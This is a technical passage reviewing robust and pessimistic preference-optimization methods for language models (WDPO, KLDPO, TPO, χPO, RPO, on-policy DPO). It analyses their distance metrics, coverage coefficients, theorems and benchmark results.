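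For a yes-or-no measure of harm, $L$ depends on how close the nearest failure is. Suppose an assistant answers 1% of prompts harmfully, and every other prompt is 0.2 away from a variant that the assistant would answer harmfully. Under the first-order distance, a radius of 0.1 allows an average move of 0.1, so half of the total probability can move to these variants, and the worst-case rate is 51%. At a radius of 0.2, the worst-case rate is 100%. The second-order distance, which averages squared distances and takes the square root, restricts long moves more. At a radius of 0.1 it allows an average squared distance of 0.01. Each move has a squared distance of 0.04, so a quarter of the probability can move, and the worst-case rate is 26%. But if the harmful variants are only 0.02 away, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case rate of 100% under either distance.

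### What distance between texts means

These calculations took the distances as given, but for text, choosing them is most of the problem. For example, the answer "You can take these two medicines together as long as you have no history of stomach ulcers or kidney disease" has 20 words, and changing "can" to "cannot" reverses the advice. If the metric is the share of words that differ, the reversed answer is at a distance of 0.05 from the original, while a rewording that keeps the advice but changes 15 of the words is at a distance of 0.75. A first-order ball of radius 0.05 then includes a population in which every such answer gives the opposite advice, but excludes one in which a tenth of the answers have been reworded this much. A guarantee over this ball would be nearly impossible to achieve, and it still wouldn't cover an ordinary change in how people write.

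The theorem for WDPO, Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein version of robust DPO, does not specify the metric $d$. The proof requires little more than that distances are never negative. If its coverage assumption held, the proof would work equally well with $d$ as the distance between two texts in alphabetical order.

A more deliberate choice comes from Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, who make a robust version of REBEL, a method that fits differences in the policy's log-probabilities to differences in reward. Each data point has a feature gap $\Delta\psi$ (the difference between the feature vectors of its two responses), a reward gap $\Delta r$ and a label $y$. Their distance is

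$$d(z,z')=\|\Delta\psi-\Delta\psi'\|_2+|\Delta r-\Delta r'|+|y-y'| .$$

Sahu and Wells argue that realistic errors in preference data are near-identical responses, wrong labels and small errors in the reward, and that each term of their metric covers one of these. They say two points are close exactly when an expert would find their preference information almost identical. That holds only if the features and the reward reflect the differences an expert would see. If the reward model gives two answers very different scores because "cannot" reverses the advice in one of them, the metric puts them far apart, as it should. But the distance can be almost zero if the scores barely differ, even though one answer is much more harmful. The metric is therefore least reliable where the reward model is wrong. Sahu and Wells also chose it because it keeps $L$ small, but this is the $L$ of the training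 loss, and a small value does not limit how fast harm can change.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets separate radii for the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels, so the three don't have to share one scale. Groups have no natural distance between them, so the method uses total variation distance to limit how far the group proportions can shift. Flipping a label counts as a change of 1. Replacing one prompt with another counts as a change of half the squared Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the network. The responses cannot change.

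The label part is the easiest to interpret, since a radius of 0.05 means that at most 5% of the judgements on a given pair reverse. It also does something that the chi-squared ball in DPO-PRO could not, which is to allow for doubt about a label that rests on a single vote. With margin $M$, the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\rho\max(M,0).$$

For a positive margin, this is the average DPO loss when the label is wrong with probability $\rho$. It is lowest at $M=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 4.6 for $\rho=0.01$ and 2.9 for $\rho=0.05$. The plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the penalty still affects the model after long training, when reweighting may not.

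The prompt part is harder to defend because it changes the prompt but keeps the responses and the label fixed. Suppose the prompt is "Can I take this medicine with alcohol?" and the preferred answer is "No, that would be dangerous." Replacing "with" by "without" makes that answer wrong, but the label still marks it as preferred. Training on the worst nearby prompt then pushes the model to answer both questions the same way. If a synonym and a reversal are equally far from the original in the embedding space, the method can't make the model robust to the synonym without also teaching it to ignore the reversal.

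### From WDPO's worst case to its code

WDPO's gradient penalty comes from treating the loss as linear over short distances. If example $z_i$ moves by a small vector $\delta_i$, its loss changes by about $\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\cdot\delta_i$. A second-order ball of radius $\rho$ requires the average of $\|\delta_i\|^2$ to be at most $\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest average increase is then $\rho$ times the root mean square of the gradients, so the robust loss is approximately

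$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2}.$$

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt proved that the two losses have the same minimum, up to an error of order $1/n$, if the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Xu and colleagues rely on this theorem.

That condition suits sampling noise, since the error of an average over $n$ examples also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. (Sahu and Wells point out that for high-dimensional data, even a ball that reliably contains the source distribution may need a larger radius.) But the condition doesn't suit a change of users. Suppose the hospital's patients are at distance 0.05 from the training population, and the radius is exactly $1/\sqrt n$. With fewer than 400 examples, a ball around the training population includes the patients. With 10,000 examples, the radius is 0.01 and the ball excludes them. The guarantee no longer covers the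 patients because more training data was collected, although the two populations are as far apart as before. If the radius is kept at 0.05, the theorem no longer shows that the gradient penalty approximates the worst case.

WDPO's code needs a gradient with respect to text, but a language model receives text as integers, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and one can't differentiate with respect to an integer. The code therefore takes the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, the lookup table that gives each token its vector before the rest of the network processes it. The metric, which the theorem left open, is then Euclidean distance between sequences of token vectors. Replacing one token moves only one vector, so a one-token edit that reverses a text's meaning again covers a shorter distance than a long rewording.

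Real texts are also isolated points in this space, so most of the small moves covered by the penalty end at points that don't correspond to any real text. The Llama experiments use penalty strengths of 0.005 and 0.01. If 0.005 is read as a second-order radius, it allows an average squared distance of 0.000025. If swapping a token moves the embeddings by a distance of 1, that allows one token swap per 40,000 examples.

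Labels have no embedding, so the penalty leaves them fixed. This is a strange omission in a method meant for users with different preferences, who may read the same two responses and choose the other one. For a pair with margin $M$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_z\ell=-\sigma(-M)\,\nabla_z M .$$

As the margin $M$ on a pair grows, the gradient penalty tends to shrink, while the worst-case loss over label flips increases. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ in the penalty falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the penalty nearly vanishes once the model is confident about the pair, unless $\nabla_z M$ grows as fast as this factor shrinks. But if a new user disagrees about a pair with a margin of 4, its loss rises from 0.018 to 4.018.

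The last change removes the square root from the penalty. Training splits each batch across several processors, so the average inside the root covers only a few examples and is very noisy. Xu and colleagues instead add $\rho_o\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2$ to each example's loss, where $\rho_o$ is the penalty strength. They justify this with the inequality $\sqrt x<x$, which would make the new penalty an upper bound on the old one but holds only when $x>1$. At a mean squared gradient of 100, the new penalty is ten times the intended one, but at 0.01 it is only a tenth of it. In the Llama experiments $\beta$ is 0.01, so at the start of training the loss gradient is 0.005 times the gradient of the log-ratio difference that $\beta$ multiplies. That second gradient would need a norm above 200 for the bound to hold. Xu and colleagues don't report whether their runs met this condition.

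This leaves DPO with a penalty on sensitivity to small changes in the embeddings. The penalty may well be a useful regularizer, but experiments would have to show whether it protects against a shift in preferences.

### WDPO and KLDPO in experiments

The most controlled of these experiments uses a small GPT-2 model and a classifier that scores texts for five emotions. Xu and colleagues took the first four tokens of each text in an emotion dataset as a prompt, generated two continuations, and labelled the better one using a weighted mixture of the anger and fear scores. Fear had 90% of the weight in training. They then scored the trained models under mixtures that gave anger more weight. Plain DPO's performance fell markedly, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and outperformed it. The pattern was the same with geometric mixtures of the two scores.

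A robust method should behave this way, but a method that learns the training preference less thoroughly could too. All runs used $\beta=0.1$ and lasted 40 epochs, which is long for plain DPO. The comparison would be more informative if it included DPO with a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop.

The next experiment replaces emotions with scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote two responses to each prompt, and an equal mixture of two objectives determined which one was preferred. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five test objectives, whichever pair of objectives they were trained on. In one of the three runs, the training objectives, correctness and helpfulness, were also among the test objectives. As in the experiments of Mandal and colleagues, a gain on a training objective suggests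 better training in general rather than protection against a shift.

For the largest experiment, the models generated ten responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores formed a preference pair. The trained models were then tested on six standard benchmarks. The table shows percentage scores for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. Its last column comes from Jian and Yang, who also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with plain DPO on responses scored by ArmoRM.

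| Benchmark | 3B DPO | 3B KLDPO | 3B WDPO | 8B DPO | 8B KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 8B DPO by Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 55 | 74 | 62 | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 45 | 46 | 45 | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 8 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 36 | 35 | 36 | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
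| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 30 | 32 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

WDPO's only clear gain at 3 billion parameters is on IFEval, and it loses two points on MATH. On the 1-billion-parameter model, its best IFEval score was 52, against 48 for DPO. Xu and colleagues didn't run it at 8 billion, because the method needs two gradient computations per step. KLDPO gains much more, but at 8 billion parameters it loses eight points on MuSR, and ten with $\tau=0.005$. Most of that loss comes from two of the three subtasks. Accuracy fell from 40% to 26% on questions about where characters believe objects are, and from 35% to 28% or lower on assigning people to teams.

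The last column makes KLDPO's gains at 8 billion parameters look less impressive. Another team's plain DPO comes within three points of KLDPO on every benchmark, including MATH, where the first team's DPO scored 3%. The training settings differed and the scoring may have too, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that KLDPO mostly avoided some damage that DPO did in the first team's setup. At 3 billion parameters, the same check explains the gain in mathematics, where Jian and Yang's DPO scored 21.4, but not the gain on IFEval, where it scored 61.5 against KLDPO's 74.

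None of these experiments shows that the tested shift lay inside the ball that the method trained for. This would have been easy to check in the emotion and ArmoRM experiments, because the judge is a program. One could relabel the training pairs with the test mixture and count how many winners change. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1 and nothing else changes, the share of changed winners is an upper limit on the first-order distance, and its square root is an upper limit on the second-order distance. A second-order ball of radius 0.01 then allows one changed label in 10,000. Moving most of the weight from fear to anger almost certainly changes far more than that. KLDPO's ball around the training sample allows no changed labels, since reweighting can't give a pair a label it never had. No ball in a space of preference pairs includes a benchmark such as a mathematics test, whatever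 the radius, because the test contains no preference pairs.

### TPO with one radius for each kind of shift

Each part of TPO should help most against a different kind of shift, which allows a sharper test. Jian and Yang built one from the same emotion dataset. For the first shift, they clustered the examples into six groups by their embeddings and changed the group proportions at test time. For the second, they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and for the third, they changed the mixture of rewards behind the labels. A fourth test combined all three. The table shows how often a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked a pair correctly.

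| Training | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, preferences only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

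The full method is best in every column, but its individual parts don't consistently do best against the shifts they were designed for. Against a shift in preferences, the prompt part alone reaches 85.0%, while the preference part reaches 83.3%. Against a shift in groups, the group part is ahead by only 0.2 points on average, and on the worst group it scores 76.8% while the prompt part scores 80.4%. If the gains came from preparing for the right set of distributions, each part should clearly outperform the others on its own shift. The gains seem more likely to come from a general benefit of perturbing the embeddings, which would also explain why WDPO does well here.

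That benefit depends on the model. On Llama with 1 billion parameters, WDPO's average accuracy was lower than plain DPO's under every shift, by 0.03 points for prompts and up to 1.6 points for preferences. Among seven methods, WDPO's average rank across all tests on Llama was 5.8, compared with 4.15 for DPO. On Qwen, WDPO's average rank was 3.2 and DPO's was 5.3. Full TPO had the best average accuracy on both models.

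TPO's code also departs from its Wasserstein ball. It fixes the penalty $\eta$ in advance, which is harmless in itself because any penalty gives a valid upper limit. But it also keeps each prompt's transport cost within the radius, while the ball limits only the average. In the earlier example, where a harmful variant has a transport cost of 0.2 and the radius is 0.1, the ball allows half the prompts to move there and the code allows none. The code then searches for the worst permitted prompt with a few steps of gradient ascent, which may miss it. Its final loss is therefore not an upper limit on the worst case over the ball.

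On the six benchmarks, TPO scored close to plain DPO except on IFEval. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the IFEval score rose from 75.4 to 79.6 with a label radius of 0.005 and to 77.5 with 0.01. A radius of zero gave 77.6, so about half of the best gain came without any protection against label flips.

Jian and Yang also flipped some training labels and tested on clean ones. With random flips, a method built for random label noise did best, and TPO generally beat DPO. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, TPO did best at the higher flip rates, probably because it penalizes large margins. TPO's label ball doesn't explain this result, because the radius applies to each pair separately. A radius of 0.05 allows at most 5% of the judgements on any one pair to reverse, but correcting a flipped pair requires reversing all of them.

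A single radius for the whole dataset would include such corrections. Suppose 95 pairs have a margin of 2 and five have a margin of 10. A radius of 0.05 for each pair adds at most 0.12 to the average loss, whereas the same radius for the whole dataset adds 0.5 in the worst case, when the five pairs with a margin of 10 are reversed.

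## Whether the data cover what the trained model says

The ambiguity sets so far describe changes in the users or in their labels. Training also causes a shift, because it moves the policy away from the responses the reward model learned from. In theorems about preference training, a coverage coefficient summarizes this shift and bounds how much larger the reward model's errors can be on the trained policy's responses than on the reference policy's.

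### Three coefficients

The strictest coefficient is the largest density ratio, $C_\infty^\pi=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. If a policy gives one response a probability of 10% and the reference gives it one in a million, this coefficient is at least 100,000. A milder coefficient averages the ratio over the policy's own responses. For a single prompt,

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

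where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of $\tfrac12$. The average is 1 when the two policies agree and about 10,000 in the example.

This average matters because of a short calculation. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root mean square over the reference policy's responses, which training data can keep small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over another policy's responses satisfies

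$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|e|\right]\le\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a coefficient of 100, the average error is at most 0.2. With a coefficient of 10,000, the limit is 2, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1.

Both coefficients allow the errors to take any shape. In practice the reward model comes from some class $\mathcal R$ of functions, and a class with few degrees of freedom can't be accurate on the data and wildly wrong elsewhere. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, therefore use a coefficient relative to the class. Writing $e_r=r^*-r$ for the error of a candidate reward $r$, it is

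$$C_{\mathcal R}=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[e_r(y)-e_r(y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(e_r(y)-e_r(y'))^2\big]}},$$

or zero if that is larger. The baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is there because comparisons only reveal differences between scores.

Most theorems assume that the reference policy generated the training responses. If another model generated them, the denominator of each coefficient has to use that model's probabilities instead, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. For the two-model pairs in OLMo 3's data, a coefficient computed from the reference policy would not describe the training responses.

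### Pessimism

Suppose training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest learned reward. Its regret against a comparison policy $\pi^*$ has two sources: the learned reward may be too low for $\pi^*$, and it may be too high for $\hat\pi$. The calculation above bounds their sum by $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$. A reader can choose a $\pi^*$ that the data cover well, but training determines $\hat\pi$. Training favors responses that the reward model overrates, and these tend to be where the data are thin. A theorem of this kind therefore needs good coverage for every policy that training might reach.

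Pessimism removes that requirement by trusting a high score less when few training responses support it. Suppose training subtracts $\beta C^\pi$ from the score of each policy. The second source of regret then becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}-\beta C^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

whatever the coverage of $\hat\pi$ turns out to be. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\beta=0.01$ it never exceeds 0.01. The price is an extra $\beta C^{\pi^*}$ in the first source, because the penalty also applies to the comparison policy. So the whole bound now depends only on how well the data cover $\pi^*$. Since the reference policy has a coefficient of 1, it also follows that training can't end up much below the reference.

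A KL penalty protects less against reward model error than a chi-squared penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. In the example with the one-in-a-million response, the KL divergence is about 1.06, so at $\beta=0.01$ the KL penalty subtracts about 0.01, while the reward model's average error could be as large as 2. The chi-squared penalty subtracts 100.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues add this penalty to DPO's KL penalty and call the result χPO. DPO works because, under a KL penalty, the reward equals $\beta\log z$ plus a constant, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi$ is the best policy. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give a response probability zero, and then that response's reward can't be recovered from the policy. χPO therefore uses both penalties, which together correspond to the function $f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$. Its derivative,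 $z+\log z$, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss. The method also clips the margin, but otherwise the code is the same as DPO's.

For large ratios, $z$ is far bigger than $\log z$, so a high reward raises a response's probability much less than it would under a KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a response can become up to 22,000 times as likely as under the reference with a KL penalty, but only about 9 times as likely with the mixed penalty. This is a drawback when the reward is right. In the earlier example of the curt and the careful answer, the mixed penalty at $\beta=0.1$ raises the careful answer's probability from 10% to 72%, while DPO would raise it to 99.96%.

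The main theorem holds for a finite class $\Pi$ of policies and true rewards between 0 and $R$. With $n$ preference pairs, a suitable $\beta$, and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V$ limits the range of the rewards that the policies imply and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The suitable $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. Without that knowledge, the theorem gives $C^{\pi^*}$ in place of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is much better than the other, the labels almost always agree, and they carry little information about how much better it is. At $R=5$ this factor alone is 22,000.

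The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which rules out circular preferences. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of that policy is then not enough. Even with only two candidate preference models and density ratios of at most 2, every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of the models, no matter how much data it gets.

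Their counterexample to DPO has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $\frac{1}{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, and a bad response otherwise. The safe response has reward 0.5 and the bad one 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With 1,000 pairs, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

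The result depends on the penalty. At $\beta=0.05$, DPO gives 96% of its probability to the worthless rare response, and its regret against always giving the safe response is 0.48. χPO gives the rare response 0.5%, for a regret of 0.003. A larger $\beta$ can reduce DPO's regret here, but only to about 0.03. Huang and colleagues show that in a version with two prompts, for any $\beta$, DPO's regret can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving the regret then requires squaring the number of examples, whereas χPO needs four times as many. The example also reproduces a puzzling drop in the probability of preferred responses that several groups have seen during real DPO training. Here the safe response falls from 50% to 4%, although it is the best response in the data.

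The experiment uses a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and TL;DR, a task of summarizing online posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline summary.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

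At the usual setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch, the difference is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The large gaps appear with longer training or a weaker penalty. But χPO adds the chi-squared term to the KL term, so the same $\beta$ gives it a stronger penalty, and the rows don't compare penalties of equal strength. It is fairer to compare each method's best result, and those are level. Bad settings hurt χPO much less, which is useful in itself, but it also lost eight points between the second and fourth epochs at $\beta=0.05$.

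Some guarantees don't require pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that fitting a policy greedily to the estimated preferences, with no allowance for uncertainty, requires a number of samples that grows only like $1/\epsilon$ in the target error $\epsilon$. The result still depends on coverage, through its own coverage coefficient.

### A supervised loss as the pessimist

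Many developers add an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses to DPO because it seems to stabilize training. Liu and colleagues derive this recipe from a pessimistic game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses a reward function. The adversary's reward function must fit the preference data reasonably well, and among those that do, the adversary favors one that makes the policy score poorly relative to the baseline. A policy that relies on responses the data don't cover does poorly, because the adversary can give those responses low rewards.

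Playing this game with a language model would be very expensive. If the order of the moves doesn't matter, though, the learner can move second, and its best reply is the familiar reweighting of the reference policy. Substituting it, as in the derivation of DPO, leaves the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the supervised loss, with weight $\eta\beta$. Liu and colleagues call the method RPO and use the preferred responses as the baseline. Suppose, for example, that the only data point is a preference for response a over response b, and that a third response, c, is worthless. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. Adding the supervised loss moves all of it to a.

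The theorem about the game, unlike the one for χPO, comes with explicit constants. For rewards between 0 and $R$ and $M$ candidate reward functions,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_{\mathcal R}^2+1)\sqrt{\log(M/\delta)}+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt n}.$$

To apply this to the loss above, Liu and colleagues assume that the class of rewards is convex, or close enough to convex for the order of moves not to matter. Linear reward models satisfy this assumption. A neural network of fixed size generally doesn't, because it may be unable to represent the average of two functions that it can represent.

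Huang and colleagues show that the condition is essential. In the example with the two rare responses, the class contains only two rewards, and DPO with the supervised term fails like plain DPO, whatever weight that term has. A convex class would also contain the average of the two rewards, which rates both rare responses at 0.5. The adversary would choose that average because the learner can gain less under it, and at $\beta=0.05$ the learner would then give the safe response 99.8% of the time. A very large network may come close to representing such averages, but the theorem doesn't cover approximate convexity, and it also assumes an exact minimizer.

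Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. RPO kept the probability of the preferred responses higher than DPO did, but this is hardly evidence for the theory, because RPO's added term trains for it directly. GPT-4 chose RPO's answers over DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts each, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a larger set of questions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. On it, the win rate adjusted for length rose from 21.2% with DPO to 23.3% with RPO for the first model, and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

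Liu and colleagues also extend the guarantee to new prompts. The bound grows in proportion to the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in use to its probability in training. If 1% of the training prompts are about medicines and all of a hospital's prompts are, that ratio is at least 100, and offsetting it takes 10,000 times as much data. To check the condition on two benchmarks, they represented each prompt by a vector of 1,536 numbers, projected the vectors onto a two-dimensional plot, and observed that the benchmark prompts fell among the training prompts. This is one of the few attempts to compare a coverage condition with real data, but it can't support the conclusion that the condition approximately holds, because two sets of points can overlap in two dimensions and be completely separate in the other 1,534. The plot also leaves out the responses.

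### Long responses

Coverage coefficients look manageable when a response is a single choice. A language model makes hundreds of choices per response, and this changes the numbers completely. Suppose that at each position the reference policy picks one of two synonyms with equal probability, while the comparison policy picks the first one 55% of the time, independently at each position. For one token, the average density ratio is

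$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.5}+\frac{0.45^2}{0.5}=1.01,$$

so the chi-squared divergence is 0.01, and the KL divergence is 0.005. Over a whole response, the KL divergences of the tokens add up, but the average ratios multiply. After 1,000 tokens the KL divergence is 5, a moderate value, while $C^\pi=1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$.

These numbers can be plugged directly into the theorem of Liu and colleagues. This example assumes rewards between 0 and 1, 95% confidence, and 60,000 pairs, roughly the number of prompts in UltraFeedback. It also assumes only two candidate rewards, the fewest that leave anything to learn, which differ in the way that is worst for this policy. If the reference policy wrote all the responses and is also the baseline, $C_{\mathcal R}^2$ is then half the chi-squared divergence.

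| Tokens | KL | $C^\pi$ | Largest ratio | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 14,000 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 20 | $2.6\times10^{12}$ | 0.70 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 145 | $5\times10^{20}$ | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 21,000 | $2.5\times10^{41}$ | 696 |

Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound becomes vacuous at about 340 tokens, or around a page of text. At 1,000 tokens, bringing it down to 1 would take 29 billion preference pairs. The χPO theorem gives a tighter bound, because with the right $\beta$ it depends only on the square root of $C^\pi$. If its hidden constant is 1 and $V=2$, the bound is about 17 at 1,000 tokens. A realistic class of policies loosens it further. An update that takes 7,000 bits to write down, like the small ones in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues, corresponds to $2^{7000}$ possible policies, which puts the χPO bound above 4 even with perfect coverage.

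Using the coefficient relative to a reward class can make the bound much smaller. Suppose the two candidate rewards differ only in how much they value the share of first synonyms in a response. The comparison policy shifts that share by 0.05 on average, and two responses from the reference policy typically differ by 0.022. Dividing the first number by the second gives a coefficient of 2.24, so $C_{\mathcal R}^2$ is 5 instead of 10,000, and the bound at 1,000 tokens falls from 696 to 0.42. It now grows in proportion to length, not exponentially. This improvement comes from the assumption about the rewards, not from better data. If a single "not" in a particular place can turn a good answer into a dangerous one, the reward isn't a function of averages like this share, and the smaller coefficient doesn't apply.

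Treating tokens as independent is a simplification. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different statistic, the coverage profile, which is the probability that the density ratio of a response exceeds some number $N$. This is relevant to how often good responses will be missing when a developer samples about $N$ responses from a model and keeps the best. In the synonym example with 1,000 tokens, the huge average ratio comes from a small minority of responses. Half of the comparison policy's responses have a ratio below about 150, and only 0.3% have a ratio above a million.

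Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and compared them with the distribution that generated the training data. KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. So not every measure of coverage has to grow exponentially. But their theorems are about learning to imitate data and then picking the best of several samples, and a good coverage profile doesn't improve the bounds above, because those contain the average ratio.

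A developer can estimate the average ratio for a trained policy and its reference by sampling responses from the trained policy, computing both probabilities of each, and averaging the ratios, but an accurate estimate can require a very large sample. In the synonym example, half of the average comes from responses with a ratio above roughly 2.8 million, and only about one response in a thousand has a ratio that high. A developer who samples a few hundred responses will usually get an answer that is far too low. Estimating the average to within 10% would take around 1.5 million samples. The average ratio for the ideal policy cannot be measured at all, since nobody can compute that policy's probabilities. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their profile when the data distribution is unknown.

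### Fresh samples from the current policy

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is to collect labels on the model's current responses. In on-policy DPO, each round samples new pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains labels, and trains on them. Kim and colleagues explain why this helps even without deliberate exploration. The first round moves the policy somewhat closer to the target, so it produces target-like responses more often. This makes the next batch more informative, and the process repeats in later rounds.

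They prove this for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, with a coverage coefficient $C$ based on the variance of those features. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the initial policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs to find the target parameters to within $\epsilon$. On-policy DPO needs about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ or $C\log(R/\epsilon)$ pairs, whichever is larger, where $R$ now limits the size of the parameter vector. Ignoring constants, for $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, on-policy DPO needs about 39,000 pairs, compared with a million for methods limited to the initial policy's responses.

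Fresh sampling still depends on the coefficient $C$, because the first batch comes from the initial policy and must contain about $C$ pairs before the improvement starts. It speeds up learning about responses that the model already gives occasionally, but it doesn't speed up finding a response with a probability of one in a million. It also doesn't change the prompts, so a hospital's questions remain as rare as before.

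In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM labelling the responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three epochs of DPO on a fixed set of responses. With on-policy DPO, it was 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, so the gain isn't just a better fit to ArmoRM. But on-policy training also used three times as many labelled pairs in total, because each round added new ones. A run with three times as many responses from the initial policy would show how much of the gain comes from fresher data rather than more data.

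The other limit is the theory's assumption that each label follows the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that otherwise the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. When a reward model supplies the labels, its error adds a separate term to the bound, and more rounds do not reduce it.

Sampling from the current policy can even make coverage worse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best response. Suppose a model gives a best response (reward 1) with probability 17%, a nearly as good one (reward 0.95) with probability 70%, and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. A plain policy-gradient step raises the average reward but lowers the probability of the best response, because the more common good response gains faster. The paper proves that this can continue until the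 best response is exponentially rare and training stalls, even if the model starts with a one-in-six chance of giving it. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this, since a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is also too weak to stop the decline.

That paper's remedy is to keep the penalty strong but periodically reset the reference to the latest policy. Kim and colleagues warn against a nearly identical procedure. Each reset applies the reward again, so five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ end at the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$. In their experiment, REBEL, which resets this way, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, though a drop that small could be noise.

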